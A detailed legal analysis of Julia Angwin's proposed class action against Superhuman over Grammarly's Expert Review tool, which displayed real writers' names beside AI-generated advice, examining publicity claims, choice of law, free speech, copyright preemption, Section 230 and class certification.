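Angwin's claim for unjust enrichment does not depend on the word "trade", but if New York law governs, it will probably fail too. Oetken dismissed the same claim in the voice actors' case, quoting an earlier decision that the Civil Rights Law displaces "all common law claims" over the unauthorised use of a person's name or image. This rule goes back to Roberson. New York's judges never recognised a right of this kind, so it exists only by statute, and a plaintiff can't avoid the statute's limits by renaming the claim. Oetken noted one state court decision from 1988 that let a fraud claim proceed alongside section 51, but fraud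 involves a separate wrong, whereas Angwin's unjust enrichment claim concerns the same use of names as her other claims.

Pleading in the alternative does not solve this. Angwin would need the claim most if a judge decided that Expert Review had not used her name for advertising or trade, but the judge would then probably dismiss it on the ground that the legislature had chosen not to prohibit such uses. The claim has a better chance if California law applies, because California recognises a common-law right of publicity alongside its statute.

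## The California claims and which state's law applies

California law would improve Angwin's chances on her fallback claim, and two of her publicity claims also rest on it. Neither of those two depends on the word "trade", which is the basis of Superhuman's best argument against her New York claim. But Angwin lives in New York, and a court there may not let her use California law at all.

### What California law requires

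For her common-law claim, Angwin must show that Superhuman used her identity to its own advantage, without her consent, and that this injured her. The use of her name and the lack of consent are hardly in doubt. California courts interpret "advantage" broadly. *Misappropriation of Name or Likeness in California*, Trellis' guide to the case law, quotes *Orthopedic Systems v. Schlein*, in which an appeals court accepted any advantage, "commercially or otherwise". Angwin probably wouldn't have to prove that anyone subscribed because of her. It should be enough that Grammarly used experts' names to make its advice look better.

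The statutory claim, under section 3344 of the California Civil Code, is harder to prove. According to the same decision, a plaintiff needs everything in the common-law claim and must also show that the defendant used the name knowingly and that the use had a direct connection to a commercial purpose. The two California claims differ from New York's statute as follows:

| | New York, sections 50 and 51 | California common law | California, section 3344 |
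|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Matters only for exemplary damages, which punish the defendant | Not required | Required |
| Consent | Written, in advance | Any form | In advance, but not necessarily written |
| Name inside a product | Covered if the use is for advertising or trade | Covered if the use is to the defendant's advantage | Covered if the name is "on or in products, merchandise, or goods" |

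When Clint Eastwood sued the *National Enquirer* in the early 1980s, the statute covered only advertising and soliciting purchases, according to the text quoted in *Eastwood v. Superior Court*. The legislature added the words "on or in products" in 1984, so Angwin does not need to find an advertisement with her name in it.

Superhuman could reply that Grammarly is a service. Section 3344 mentions services only in the part about advertising and selling, not in the part about using names "on or in" products. The *Class Action Complaint* makes this reply a little easier by referring at one point to "Expert Review services". But most people would call a piece of software a product, and Grammarly did so itself in one version of its disclaimer, which began "References to experts in this product".

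Her lawyers also allege that Superhuman used the names to sell access to the tool, a theory that would apply even if the tool is a service. That theory would require a closer link between the names and the subscriptions, though, and Superhuman can say that customers saw the names only after they had started using the feature.

Section 3344 exempts the use of a name "in connection with any news, public affairs, or sports broadcast or account", and in political campaigns. The common-law claim has a similar limit, as a California appeals court explained in *Montana v. San Jose Mercury News, Inc.* (1995). The quarterback Joe Montana lost that case over posters the newspaper had made from its pages about his Super Bowl victories. Expert Review fits this exemption poorly, for the same reason that its comments are hard to see as news under New York law.

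Eastwood accused the *Enquirer* of inventing a story about him. The court held that the exemption for news does not protect a publisher who knows a story is false or recklessly disregards the truth, according to LexPlug's summary of *Eastwood v. Superior Court*. Angwin could make a similar argument about advice she never gave, though Superhuman could again rely on the words "inspired by", as in its answer to the Spahn case.

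### Did Superhuman "knowingly" use her name?

Mehrotra told The Verge that the names came from language models and that the company didn't tag its logs by expert. If he is right, perhaps nobody at Superhuman knew before March 2026 that the tool was using Angwin's name. Her lawyers allege that the company knowingly used her name, but they don't describe how it chose the names.

Superhuman can argue that a company cannot knowingly use a name that none of its employees has seen. It knew the tool would name some real people, but that is not the same as knowing it would name Angwin. A shop that prints mugs with whatever text its customers enter knows that some will enter a celebrity's name, but it would be harsh to say the shop knowingly used each of those names.

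Angwin can answer that section 3344 applies to anyone who knowingly uses "another's name", and that Superhuman knew it was using other people's names even if it didn't know whose. Suppose the bakery tells its label printer to put a different local baker's name on each batch of bread, and never reads the labels. It would be strange if the bakery could then claim that it had not knowingly used Rosa Marino's name, because any company could escape the statute by letting software choose the names and deliberately not checking them.

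Grammarly's own software seems to have supplied most of the names, and the bakery is the better comparison for those, although the mug shop is a good one for any that users typed in through the "Choose Experts" button. So Angwin probably has the better argument, but no court seems to have ruled yet on names that a language model picked.

The rest of section 3344 doesn't settle whether a defendant must know that consent is missing. Newspapers, broadcasters and other media that carry someone else's unlawful advertisement are liable only if they had "knowledge of the unauthorized use". Since the legislature wrote that stricter requirement for them, it may have meant something looser by "knowingly uses" in the main rule. But under another subdivision, on photographs of a company's own employees, a failure to get consent may not be "a knowing use", which suggests that the defendant must know.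 Superhuman would gain little from that reading, because it knew that it hadn't asked anyone.

The company's records might make some of this argument unnecessary. The product manager and engineers who built Expert Review presumably tried it before releasing it and saw the names it displayed. If Angwin's was among them, Superhuman could hardly deny knowing that Expert Review used her name.

Superhuman's position weakened once people complained. After The Verge's report of 6 March, it could no longer claim not to know about Patel. Newton's column of 9 March identified Angwin, and the company had been corresponding with Newton that day. It did not disable the tool until 11 March. So even if "knowingly" means knowing about a particular person, Superhuman may have knowingly used Angwin's name for about two days, if the tool showed it to anyone in that time. Superhuman's logs should record whether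 it did.

Under that narrow reading, an obscure academic whom no reporter mentioned would probably have no claim under section 3344. She could still bring the common-law claim, which does not require knowledge.

Anyone who opted out by writing to the company gave it specific notice, and Mehrotra said the company did what those people asked. If so, it could block individual names, which makes it harder to argue that it had no control over the names its models produced.

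### Why the complaint relies on California

Superhuman has its headquarters in San Francisco. Angwin's lawyers allege, on information and belief, that the company gathered information about the experts, built Expert Review and distributed it to users across the country, all from there. On this theory, all the experts suffered the same wrong in California, so California law can cover them wherever they live. New York's statute could not easily cover them all, because it requires a use within New York, but the lawyers still plead the New York claim for the entire class.

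A California court might accept part of this theory. California judges compare each state's interest in applying its own law. *Choice of Law and the Right of Publicity* (LaFrance, 2019) describes two federal cases with different outcomes. In *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001), a clothing company had used Hawaii residents' names and pictures in a catalogue it distributed in California. An appeals court applied California law, reasoning that Hawaii had no interest in limiting what its own residents could recover.

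But in *Lightbourne v. Printroom* (2015), a former college football player wanted to represent players from many states against a California company that had used their photographs. The judge refused to apply California law to the players who lived elsewhere. Most states had their own publicity laws by then, and the judge thought those states had an interest in applying them to their residents.

LaFrance finds this distinction unpersuasive, because recognising no right is as much a policy choice as recognising a narrow one. *Lightbourne* is still a problem for Angwin, because New York has had a policy on this subject since 1903, and the limits of its statute are part of that policy.

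### New York's domicile rule

Angwin's more immediate problem is that she sued in New York rather than California. A federal court hearing state-law claims must follow the choice-of-law rules of the state where it sits, so Judge Koeltl must begin with New York's. To decide which state's law applies, New York courts treat the right of publicity as personal property and apply the law of the owner's domicile, or permanent home.

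The state's Court of Appeals applied this rule in 1985, when the estate of the playwright Tennessee Williams tried to stop a Manhattan theatre from naming itself after him. Williams was domiciled in Florida, so the court applied Florida law. The estate lost because Florida gave the right only to surviving spouses, children and people the dead person had licensed.

Four years later, in *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989), the federal appeals court for New York applied the rule to a living person. Ginger Rogers had sued over *Ginger and Fred*, Federico Fellini's film about two Italian dancers who imitated her and Fred Astaire. She lived in Oregon, where no court had ruled on a publicity claim. Judge Jon Newman described his task as "predicting what the New York courts would predict the Oregon courts would rule". He predicted that Oregon's courts would allow the title because it was clearly related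 to the film.

Judges in Koeltl's court have continued to follow the rule. In *Cummings v. Soul Train Holdings* (2014), a man from Illinois sued New York companies under New York law. The judge held that the man could use only Illinois law, and he lost because an exception in the Illinois statute covered his case. Angwin is a New Yorker suing a California company under California law. If Koeltl treats her the same way, she will lose both California publicity claims and keep only the one under New York's Civil Rights Law.

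One possible way around this is for Angwin to present her California claims as privacy claims. LaFrance points out that federal judges in New York treat privacy claims as ordinary civil wrongs and apply the law of the state with the strongest connection to the dispute, even when the publicity and privacy claims come from the same section of New York's statute. Angwin's lawyers may have had this in mind when they wrote that California recognises the right of publicity "as a privacy right". But the state with the strongest connection might still be New York, where Angwin lives and works and felt the injury.

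A judge in the same court applied the same test to an unjust enrichment claim in 2004, so California law could in principle govern Angwin's fallback claim for unjust enrichment even if it does not govern her publicity claims.

Angwin could also argue that the domicile rule is wrong. LaFrance makes a good case that it confuses questions of ownership with questions of injury. It makes sense for one state's law to decide which heirs own a dead person's property. But misusing someone's name is an injury, and for most injuries courts look at where the wrong took place or which state has the strongest connection to it. The rule also makes it hard for a business to know which law applies before it uses a name. These arguments are better suited to an appeal, because Judge Koeltl has to follow the appeals court's decision in *Rogers* unless New York's own law changes.

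Disputing Angwin's domicile would not work. A judge declined to apply the rule in the case of Mstislav Rostropovich, an exiled Soviet musician, because it was "virtually impossible" to say where his domicile was. But to bring the case in federal court, Angwin's lawyers stated that she is a citizen of New York, and for that purpose citizenship means domicile. Courts can hold people to such statements. Marilyn Monroe's estate had maintained for decades that her domicile was New York, which saved it California taxes. When her heirs later sought California's protection for her name and likeness, the judges held them to the estate's earlier position.

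Filing in California would at least have avoided New York's rule. In *Rams v. Def Jam Recordings* (2016), a New York federal judge used California's approach because the case had started in California before being transferred. He declined to apply the law of Denmark, where the plaintiff lived. Angwin's lawyers have not said why they chose New York, but she lives there, and the voice actors had recently won an encouraging ruling from the same court.

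### Three experts in three states

Suppose that Expert Review showed users in New York, California and Oregon the names of three people. One is Angwin. The others are a reporter who lives in California and a professor who lives in Oregon, which has no publicity statute. According to Right of Publicity Roadmap, Oregon does recognise a common-law claim for appropriating someone's name, and probably a right of publicity too. So the professor has some protection at home. Leaving aside unjust enrichment, the three would have these claims:

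| Approach | Angwin (New York) | Reporter (California) | Professor (Oregon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint as written | Both California claims and the New York claim | Both California claims and the New York claim | Both California claims and the New York claim |
| New York's domicile rule | New York claim only | Both California claims | Oregon common law only |
| California's comparison of interests | Probably the New York claim only | Both California claims | California claims under *Downing*, or Oregon law under *Lightbourne* |
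| Law of each state where users saw the name | Each state's law for uses there | Each state's law for uses there | Each state's law for uses there |

The professor does worst under the domicile rule, because Angwin's lawyers have pleaded no claim under Oregon law. They would have to amend the complaint, and the judge would have to make the same kind of prediction about Oregon law that Newman made in 1989.

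The domicile rule would also make it difficult for Angwin to represent the reporter, because Angwin would have no California claim of her own. The obvious remedy is to add plaintiffs from California and other states where many of the experts live. Plaintiffs from nine states recently sued Spokeo, a people-search company, saying it had used profiles of them to sell subscriptions. Spokeo agreed to a preliminary settlement of $10 million, according to Law360's *Spokeo Reaches $10M Settlement In Right Of Publicity Row* (2026).

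## Defences from free speech, copyright law and Section 230

Even if Angwin has a good claim under New York or California law, Superhuman can argue that federal law overrides it, citing the First Amendment's protection of free speech, the Copyright Act, or Section 230, which shields online services from liability for content that others supply. No answer or motion from the company has come to light, so it is not known to have raised any of these defences in court. Mehrotra has said publicly that the claims have no merit and that the tool only attributed ideas to their sources.

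Other AI companies have already raised free speech and copyright defences. In *Andersen et al v. Stability AI Ltd. et al*, visual artists sued the makers of AI image generators, and a defence brief argued that both the Copyright Act and the First Amendment barred the artists' publicity claims. The law firm Perkins Coie predicted that defendants in similar cases would make the same arguments.

Judge Koeltl could accept such a defence on a motion to dismiss only if the complaint itself showed that it applied. Otherwise Superhuman would have to wait until the parties had exchanged evidence.

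### Free speech

Superhuman could argue that Expert Review's suggestions were protected speech because they discussed the methods of well-known writers. A magazine critic doesn't need John Carreyrou's consent to describe how he builds a scene and advise readers to copy him, and charging for the magazine doesn't remove the speech's protection. Under this argument, Expert Review did the same thing for one reader at a time.

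The company's best authority is probably *Sarver v. Chartier*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Jeffrey Sarver, an army bomb-disposal expert, said the makers of *The Hurt Locker* had based its main character on him. The court held that letting him sue under California's right of publicity would violate the First Amendment, because the film was not an advertisement and California had no interest strong enough to justify restricting it. A New York judge doesn't have to follow the decision, but its reasoning could cover far more than films.

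Courts give less protection to speech that mainly proposes a sale, and they generally let people control the use of their names on ordinary merchandise. Software that writes comments is neither a film nor ordinary merchandise. Sarver objected to a story that he said was about him, whereas the comment "Sharpen the opening" was about a customer's draft. Superhuman could have published the same advice, or a whole essay on Angwin's methods, without her permission. She objects to having her name attached to the advice. Superhuman would reply that the name is information too, an argument it could also make under New York's statute.

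The US Supreme Court's main decision on the right of publicity is *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977). A television station had shown a human cannonball's entire 15-second act on the news, and the Court held that the First Amendment did not protect the station from the performer's claim. It compared the right of publicity with patents and copyrights, which also let people profit from their own efforts. Grammarly didn't broadcast anything Angwin had performed, so the case supports her only in a general way. But Angwin earns part of her living by editing, and selling editing advice under her name comes closer to competing with her than a news report would.

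The Court contrasted Zacchini's claim with the one under New York's statute in *Time, Inc. v. Hill* (1967). *Life* magazine had reported that a play re-enacted a family's experience as hostages, although the playwright had invented much of it. The Court held that the family could not recover damages for a false report on a matter of public interest unless the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The baseball pitcher Warren Spahn kept his victory under this stricter rule because his biographer had knowingly made up the dialogue.

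*Hill* would help Superhuman only if a private comment on a customer's draft counted as speech on a matter of public interest. Even then, Angwin could argue that the company knew she had not given the advice. Superhuman would answer that it never said she had. The "inspired by" wording therefore matters more to this defence than under the statute, where confusion is irrelevant.

Courts have also not settled whether a language model's output counts as speech under the First Amendment. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it did, at an early stage of a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI. Angwin would be wrong to rely heavily on this point, because people designed Expert Review and people read its output.

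### Transformative use

California has a test for balancing publicity rights against free speech. In *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001), an artist sold T-shirts and prints of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges. The state's Supreme Court asked whether the celebrities were among the "raw materials" of a new work or its "very sum and substance". The drawing failed the test, Schneider recounts, because it was a conventional likeness and the artist's skill was "manifestly subordinated" to exploiting the Stooges' fame. Two years later, the same court protected a comic book that turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into villainous half-worms.

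Superhuman could argue that a suggestion attributed to Angwin is nearly all new material and that her name is only one element of it. The software wrote the comment, the explanation and the sample passage about "Laura", an invented patient, and copied none of them from Angwin.

But the new material isn't about Angwin. Only her name and biography in the suggestion depict her, and Grammarly showed both literally. The tool also presented her as an authority on investigative writing, which she is. In a 2013 case over college football players in a video game, the Ninth Circuit counted it against the game's maker that the game showed the players doing what they were known for.

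Under *Comedy III*, courts also consider whether a work's value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame, which is a better question for Superhuman. Few people can have chosen Grammarly because of Angwin. But if the judge considers the single comment rather than the whole subscription, her name may well be its most valuable part. A judge would probably want evidence before deciding this, so the transformative use defence is unlikely to end the case early.

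The test also becomes irrelevant if New York's domicile rule removes the California claims. Schneider writes that New York has no such middle ground, and that a company is liable for any use that counts as advertising or trade unless it has written consent. This slightly overstates the law, since the First Amendment also limits New York's statute.

### Copyright preemption

In the *Class Action Complaint*, Angwin's lawyers object that Grammarly used the experts' published work "to craft writing advice", and say that the experts lost control of the "work product" the public associates with them. Superhuman could also reply that this is really a copyright complaint, and that a state can't use a right of publicity to give authors more control over their published work than Congress has given them.

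This is preemption, the rule that a federal law can displace a state-law claim. Under section 301 of the Copyright Act it happens when two conditions are met:

1. The claim concerns a work of a kind that copyright covers, such as an article or a recording.
2. The right that the plaintiff asserts is equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy, adapt or distribute the work.

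A claim can escape the second condition if it requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim, such as a broken promise of confidentiality. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, has held that a claim can meet the first condition even if the defendant took only unprotected material, such as ideas, from a copyrighted work. Superhuman therefore doesn't need to show that its tool copied Angwin's sentences. Preemption could still defeat her claim if her real complaint is that the tool borrowed her methods.

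The leading Second Circuit case is *Jackson v. Roberts* (2020), which Judge Koeltl has to follow. The rapper Curtis Jackson (50 Cent) sued William Roberts (Rick Ross) for releasing a free mixtape on which Roberts rapped over the music of Jackson's hit "In Da Club". Jackson's voice was still audible in the chorus, and the track listing included "Ft. 50 Cent". Jackson did not control the copyright in the recording, so he sued under Connecticut's right of publicity.

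Jackson lost for two reasons. Section 301 barred the claim over his voice because his real grievance was the use of a copyrighted recording. The court also applied a broader doctrine, implied preemption, under which a state-law claim fails if it would interfere with the copyright system without serving a substantial state interest of its own. This defeated the claim over his name too, because Roberts had neither falsely suggested that Jackson endorsed him nor invaded Jackson's privacy. In 2022 the court took a similar approach to California law when it rejected publicity claims by John Melendez, formerly of Howard Stern's radio show, over rebroadcasts of old episodes.

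Angwin answers the section 301 argument by saying that a name is not a copyrighted work. She would have the same claim if the model had never been trained on her reporting and its advice was made up. If it had been trained on everything she ever wrote but gave the advice without her name, she would have no publicity claim. Jackson was in nearly the opposite position, because without the recording he would have had little to complain about.

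Implied preemption is the greater danger to Angwin's claim, because it doesn't depend on whether a name is a work. She would have to point to an interest that copyright does not already serve, such as privacy or preventing false endorsement. Superhuman's disclaimer is not a defence to section 51 itself, but it could help the company here as evidence that nobody was misled. However, Angwin's claim threatens the copyright system less than Jackson's did. He tried to control the use of a song whose copyright belonged to others. Requiring Grammarly to ask before using Angwin's name would not stop any publisher from licensing her books.

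The fallback claim for unjust enrichment is more vulnerable to a copyright defence. In a 2004 dispute over film rights to the novel *The Thin Red Line*, the Second Circuit held that copyright law displaced an unjust enrichment claim because the defendant's enrichment did not make it different enough from an infringement claim. Angwin would have to base her claim on what Superhuman gained from using the names, rather than from her published work.

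### The face-swapping app

NeoCortext had a better preemption argument than Superhuman's and has already lost, though in California. Its app, Reface, lets users put their own faces on celebrities in film and television clips. Kyland Young, a contestant on the reality show *Big Brother*, sued under section 3344 on behalf of a proposed class. The free version added the watermark "made with reface app" to clips, and users had to pay to remove it. Young argued that the watermarked clips used his likeness to advertise the paid version.

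In 2023 a federal judge refused to dismiss Young's case against NeoCortext. The Fashion Law's *AI-Powered Face Swap App Can't Escape Star's Right of Publicity Suit* quotes the judge's reasoning that Young objected to NeoCortext's use of his likeness in advertising and merchandise, which is not a matter for copyright, rather than to the "mere republication" of images.

NeoCortext appealed and lost again. In *Young v. NeoCortext, Inc* (2024), three Ninth Circuit judges agreed that a claim over a name or likeness does not concern "a work of authorship". They also rejected the transformative-use defence at that stage, because the clips showed Young in the role he was known for and a jury could find that they had not transformed him. The judges did not consider a broader First Amendment defence, which NeoCortext had not properly raised in the lower court.

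If preemption failed in the Reface case, it should be harder to establish against Angwin, because Reface used footage that other companies owned, while the short comments in Expert Review reproduced nothing of hers except her name. Superhuman has a somewhat better argument on transformative use than Reface did, since its software wrote new text instead of altering an existing clip.

The decision also bears on whether Superhuman "knowingly" used her name. The Ninth Circuit assumed, without deciding, that section 3344 requires knowledge of the particular plaintiff. It thought Young had alleged enough by saying that he was in Reface's library, which users could search for individuals. Angwin's lawyers have described no comparable library of names, and Mehrotra's account suggests there wasn't one.

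The ruling has limited weight. It let Young continue his suit but did not find NeoCortext liable, and the judges marked it non-precedential, so it does not bind later courts, even in California. The Second Circuit has also been more willing than this panel to find that copyright law displaces publicity claims.

### Section 230 and the exception for intellectual property

If someone posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the person who wrote it but generally not Facebook. That is the effect of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. In New York's federal courts, a defendant that wants this immunity must show three things:

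1. It provides an interactive computer service, a category that includes most websites.
2. The claim rests on information that somebody else provided.
3. The claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of that information.

Section 230 immunity does not apply to intellectual property claims, so it matters whether the right of publicity is intellectual property. In *Ratermann v. Pierre Fabre USA, Inc* (2023), a judge in the court where Angwin sued held that New York's right of publicity is not intellectual property. Patty Ratermann, a model, had licensed her image for use on Instagram only. She then found it in advertisements for Avène products on the websites of Amazon, Walmart and Ulta.

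Judge Jesse Furman dismissed her claims under sections 50 and 51 against those three retailers, noting that New York courts had long treated the statute as protecting privacy. In a 1951 case about the televising of an animal trainer's half-time show, one court said the statute concerned injury to the person, not to property. Furman appears to have been the first judge to decide the point, and Judge Koeltl is free to disagree.

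Angwin's California claims might fare differently, because courts often describe the right of publicity in other states as a kind of property. But appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230's exception for intellectual property covers state law. The Ninth Circuit held in 2007 that it covers only federal law, while the Third Circuit allowed a claim under Pennsylvania's publicity statute in 2021. Goodyear (2026), in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, favours treating the right as intellectual property so that platforms would have to remove deepfakes when people complain.

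Angwin's lawyers have described California's right of publicity as "a privacy right". That description may help them get around New York's domicile rule and implied preemption, but here it would help Superhuman, because the exception doesn't cover privacy claims.

Angwin needs the exception only if Superhuman meets all three conditions, and it probably doesn't meet the second. In *Ratermann*, the court allowed Ratermann's claim against Pierre Fabre, the company whose products her picture advertised, to proceed. Superhuman resembles Pierre Fabre more than Amazon because it used the names in its own product.

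### Who provided the comments?

Under Section 230, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is a provider of that information. The Second Circuit asks whether the defendant helped develop what made the content unlawful. In Angwin's case that would be her name, which Grammarly's software attached to the advice.

Superhuman might still argue that the user was the provider. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, defend immunity for AI tools that platforms offer to advertisers. They argue that such a tool is neutral because its output depends on what the user enters and it works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful.

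Judges have not consistently accepted this argument. The following rulings, described in Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* and by the law professor Eric Goldman in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), turned largely on what each company's software did:

| Case | Use of software | Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) | Enhancing or revising advertisements | Immunity might not apply |
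| *Ryan v. X* (2024) | Moderating content with generative AI | Immunity applied |
| *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026) | Allegedly contributing to the text of advertisements | No immunity at that stage |
| *Suddeth v. Meta* (March 2026) | Promoting content through an algorithm | Immunity applied |

The plaintiffs in *Bouck* still lost a few months later, because the judge found that federal securities law displaced their claims. But the part of the decision about generative AI fits a wider pattern. In an article summarised by Munger, Tolles & Olson (2026), the lawyers Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen say courts are becoming more reluctant to grant immunity in such cases on a motion to dismiss.

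Superhuman has a weaker claim to Section 230 immunity than Meta had in *Bouck*. Meta's software helped to write advertisements that the advertisers wanted to run. A Grammarly user supplied a draft and asked for feedback, and the software produced both the comment and Angwin's name. A user who typed her name into the "Choose Experts" box would have played a larger role, but Grammarly would still have written the advice that appeared under her name.

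Superhuman could instead blame its suppliers, since Mehrotra says the names came from popular language models, many of which other firms built. This defence is also weak, because Superhuman chose to ask the models for experts and chose how to display the results, which makes it at least partly responsible. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes a case in which the judge treated LiveRamp, a company that sells data about people, as a provider of the dossiers it had helped to create.

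*TOS Formation Fails, and So Does Section 230* (Goldman, 2026) describes the closest recent decision, which doesn't involve generative AI. A professor named Judge sued Academia, a website where scholars share their papers, under California's publicity law. Academia had emailed users that Judge had mentioned their work and invited them to pay to see the mention. It argued that it was only passing on truthful information that Judge had created. In May 2026 a federal court in California rejected this defence, writing that a website may not "cloak its own advertisements as user-created content".

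Superhuman's position is weaker than Academia's in one respect, because Judge had presumably cited those users, whereas Angwin never gave the advice. But Academia had put Judge's name in advertisements, and Angwin's lawyers have not identified any that used hers.

No appeals court appears to have settled how Section 230 applies to generative AI. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court argument in 2023 that text written by AI would fall outside Section 230, but his remark was not a ruling. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to expressly deny AI companies this immunity, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it, according to Fortune (2025).

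For Section 230 to apply, the suggestions would have to be someone else's expression. Mehrotra made that harder to argue when he told Patel in an interview that users knew the tool had developed each suggestion itself. A free speech defence would also conflict with a Section 230 defence, because it would treat the suggestions as Superhuman's own expression. A defendant can plead inconsistent defences in the alternative, but Angwin's lawyers would be sure to quote the interview.

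## The proposed class, its injury and what it could recover

If Angwin's claims survive these defences, their value will depend on how many people she can represent and how much of Superhuman's income she can trace to their names. The *Class Action Complaint* defines the class as everyone in the United States "who had their names used for Expert Review" without consenting. The definition covers every platform Superhuman owns or operates, including Grammarly Enterprise, Grammarly Business, Grammarly for Education and Superhuman Go. The New York subclass includes only class members who "resided in New York State".

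The class period runs until the date of judgment, so the class would also include anyone whose name a relaunched Expert Review used without consent. The definition uses the past tense "resided", so it presumably covers a writer who has since left New York. A journalist who lives in London seems to be outside both groups, even if American customers saw her name.

### Whether a judge would certify the class

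The closest guide is *Kellman v. Spokeo, Inc.* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Spokeo, a people-search company, showed visitors free "teaser profiles" with a person's name and home address, and charged for further details. Several people profiled sued under section 3344 and similar laws, and Judge William Orrick certified classes of Californians and Ohioans. Judge Koeltl doesn't have to follow that decision, but he will apply the same Rule 23 to similar claims.

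Angwin should easily have enough people for a class. Federal courts in California and New York generally treat 40 members as sufficient. The 37 living experts listed earlier are only the ones outsiders found. Romer-Friedman said his firm had heard from "over 40 people" within 24 hours of filing, according to a BBC report republished as BusinessGhana's *Grammarly pulls AI author impersonation tool*. Some of them may not have been in the tool, and no later figure has surfaced.

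The main questions are also common to all the experts, because Grammarly's software treated them in much the same way and Superhuman had no procedure for asking any of them for permission. Orrick distinguished the Spokeo case from one about football players in a video game, where the court would have had to examine each unnamed avatar to see whom it resembled. Expert Review gave full names and short biographies, so there should be little dispute about who most of the people are.

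Angwin's claim is typical of the proposed class's in most respects. However, Superhuman could object that Newton's column gave it notice of her name but not of the name of a little-known academic, which may matter under section 3344.

Angwin must also be able to represent people whose interests differ from hers. Stephen King could presumably charge a large fee for endorsing a writing tool, while most scholars could not, so equal payments would suit the scholars better than they would suit King. Spokeo similarly objected that the plaintiffs were seeking only the legal minimum when some people might be due more. Orrick replied that there were probably few such people and that they could opt out. The objection is stronger in Angwin's case because a higher proportion of her class have commercially valuable names. King could still opt out and sue for himself, though.

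Finally, the shared questions must outweigh the individual ones. Spokeo argued that some members were public figures whose profiles might count as news, and Orrick thought the court could handle this separately. Differences between state laws are a bigger problem for Angwin. The Spokeo plaintiffs withdrew their request for nationwide classes before the ruling. If Koeltl applies the law of each expert's home state, he may refuse to certify a national class and leave Angwin with the New York subclass. Many journalists live in New York, so the subclass could well reach 40 members, but there is no public count.

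The Spokeo classes also excluded the site's registered users, some of whom might have agreed to arbitrate disputes. If Grammarly's terms include an arbitration agreement, Superhuman could try to exclude experts who had accounts. That argument would be awkward to make about people who signed up only to find out whether the company was using their names.

### Finding the names in the logs

Mehrotra told The Verge that the company's logs were not tagged by expert but that it would "have to produce it obviously for a lawsuit". If the logs contain the text that customers saw, the missing tags are a small problem, because the tool introduced its experts with the words "Applying ideas from". An engineer could search for that phrase and count the names that followed. Someone would then have to merge different versions of the same name and remove people who have died. If the logs show only that a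 customer ran the tool, the names may be lost, and people would have to rely on screenshots.

The lawyers may already have part of a list. According to the page for Computer Says Maybe's *Grand Theft Grammarly*, a podcast interview with Angwin and Romer-Friedman, people can email Romer-Friedman's firm to have their names searched in "the list of experts that Grammarly used". In March, Angwin told her readers that she still hoped to obtain a list in discovery. Her lawyers may have compiled their own from tests and from the people who contacted them, Superhuman may have supplied one since March, or the page's wording may just be loose.

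It is less clear whether the company "used" a name that never appeared on a customer's screen. Orrick certified some classes of people whose profiles a visitor had viewed just before buying a subscription, and other classes of people whose profiles were only searchable. He put off deciding whether publishing a profile that nobody viewed was enough to prove injury.

Spokeo had relied on *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that people could not sue over false information that a company had stored but never sent to anyone. The Court compared storing the information to writing a defamatory letter and leaving it in a desk drawer. Orrick thought Spokeo had taken the letter out and pinned it to a public bulletin board. Other federal judges have dismissed similar cases, and one reasoned that misappropriation "necessarily requires" somebody to see the profile.

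Each Expert Review customer saw only the names chosen for their own draft, so there was no public list. A name that stayed on an internal list and was never shown to a customer would be much like the letter in the drawer, and the person named would probably have no claim. There may be few such names. If Mehrotra is right that language models proposed experts for each draft, nearly all the names in the logs should have been shown to a customer.

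A settlement could limit payment to a smaller group. In a case against Instant Checkmate, Intelius and other people-search sites, people in seven states are eligible for payment if someone searched their name and bought a report, according to a notice from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. A similar rule for Expert Review might pay only experts whose names a free user saw before upgrading to Pro, which would probably leave most of the class with nothing.

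### Lost control, bad advice and lost payment

Angwin's lawyers say the experts lost control over the commercial use of their names. This is the easiest injury to prove for a large group, because it happened to all of them in the same way and doesn't depend on what the tool wrote. Orrick held that a similar loss of control, together with emotional distress, was enough for the Spokeo plaintiffs to sue. In March 2026 another judge in his district held that a former teacher could sue Ancestry over the use of her likeness to promote subscriptions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ancestry.com Trims Suit Over Teachers, Students Likeness in Ads* (2026).

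But lost control is hard to value in dollars. The lawyers' requests include nominal damages, a token sum for a violation that caused no measurable loss.

The harm from bad advice is harder to prove. The lawyers don't identify any user who blamed Angwin for a bad grade or a poor review at work. The Authors Guild also warns of damage to professional reputations, and quotes Angwin as saying that the advice to add a fictional person to a news story could end a journalist's career. That may be true if an editor believed she had given it, but Superhuman can point to its disclaimers and to how few people used the tool. The advice also varied by expert, and a judge could hardly assess hundreds of reputations together, so this injury probably matters more as an example of why people want control over their names.

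The experts also say they lost the fee that Superhuman should have paid them. The Authors Guild describes this as part of a wider loss. It had hoped AI-enhanced books would become a new source of income for writers, but it says technology companies are now taking that market without paying. Its main example is Amazon's "Ask this Book", which lets readers converse with a book.

Superhuman answers that it was crediting its sources, and people don't normally pay for permission to cite someone. If a court agrees, the class members lost no fee. But the court would have to consider this argument when deciding whether the company used the names commercially. If Superhuman loses on that question, it can't expect the same argument to reduce the damages to zero.

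Low usage is a better argument for a small award than against liability. Because of the lawsuit, Mehrotra would not tell Patel how often Patel's name had appeared, but he said it was "a very small number for basically everybody". Even if only ten customers had seen Angwin's name, showing it without her consent could still be unlawful, but a licence for ten displays would presumably have been cheap.

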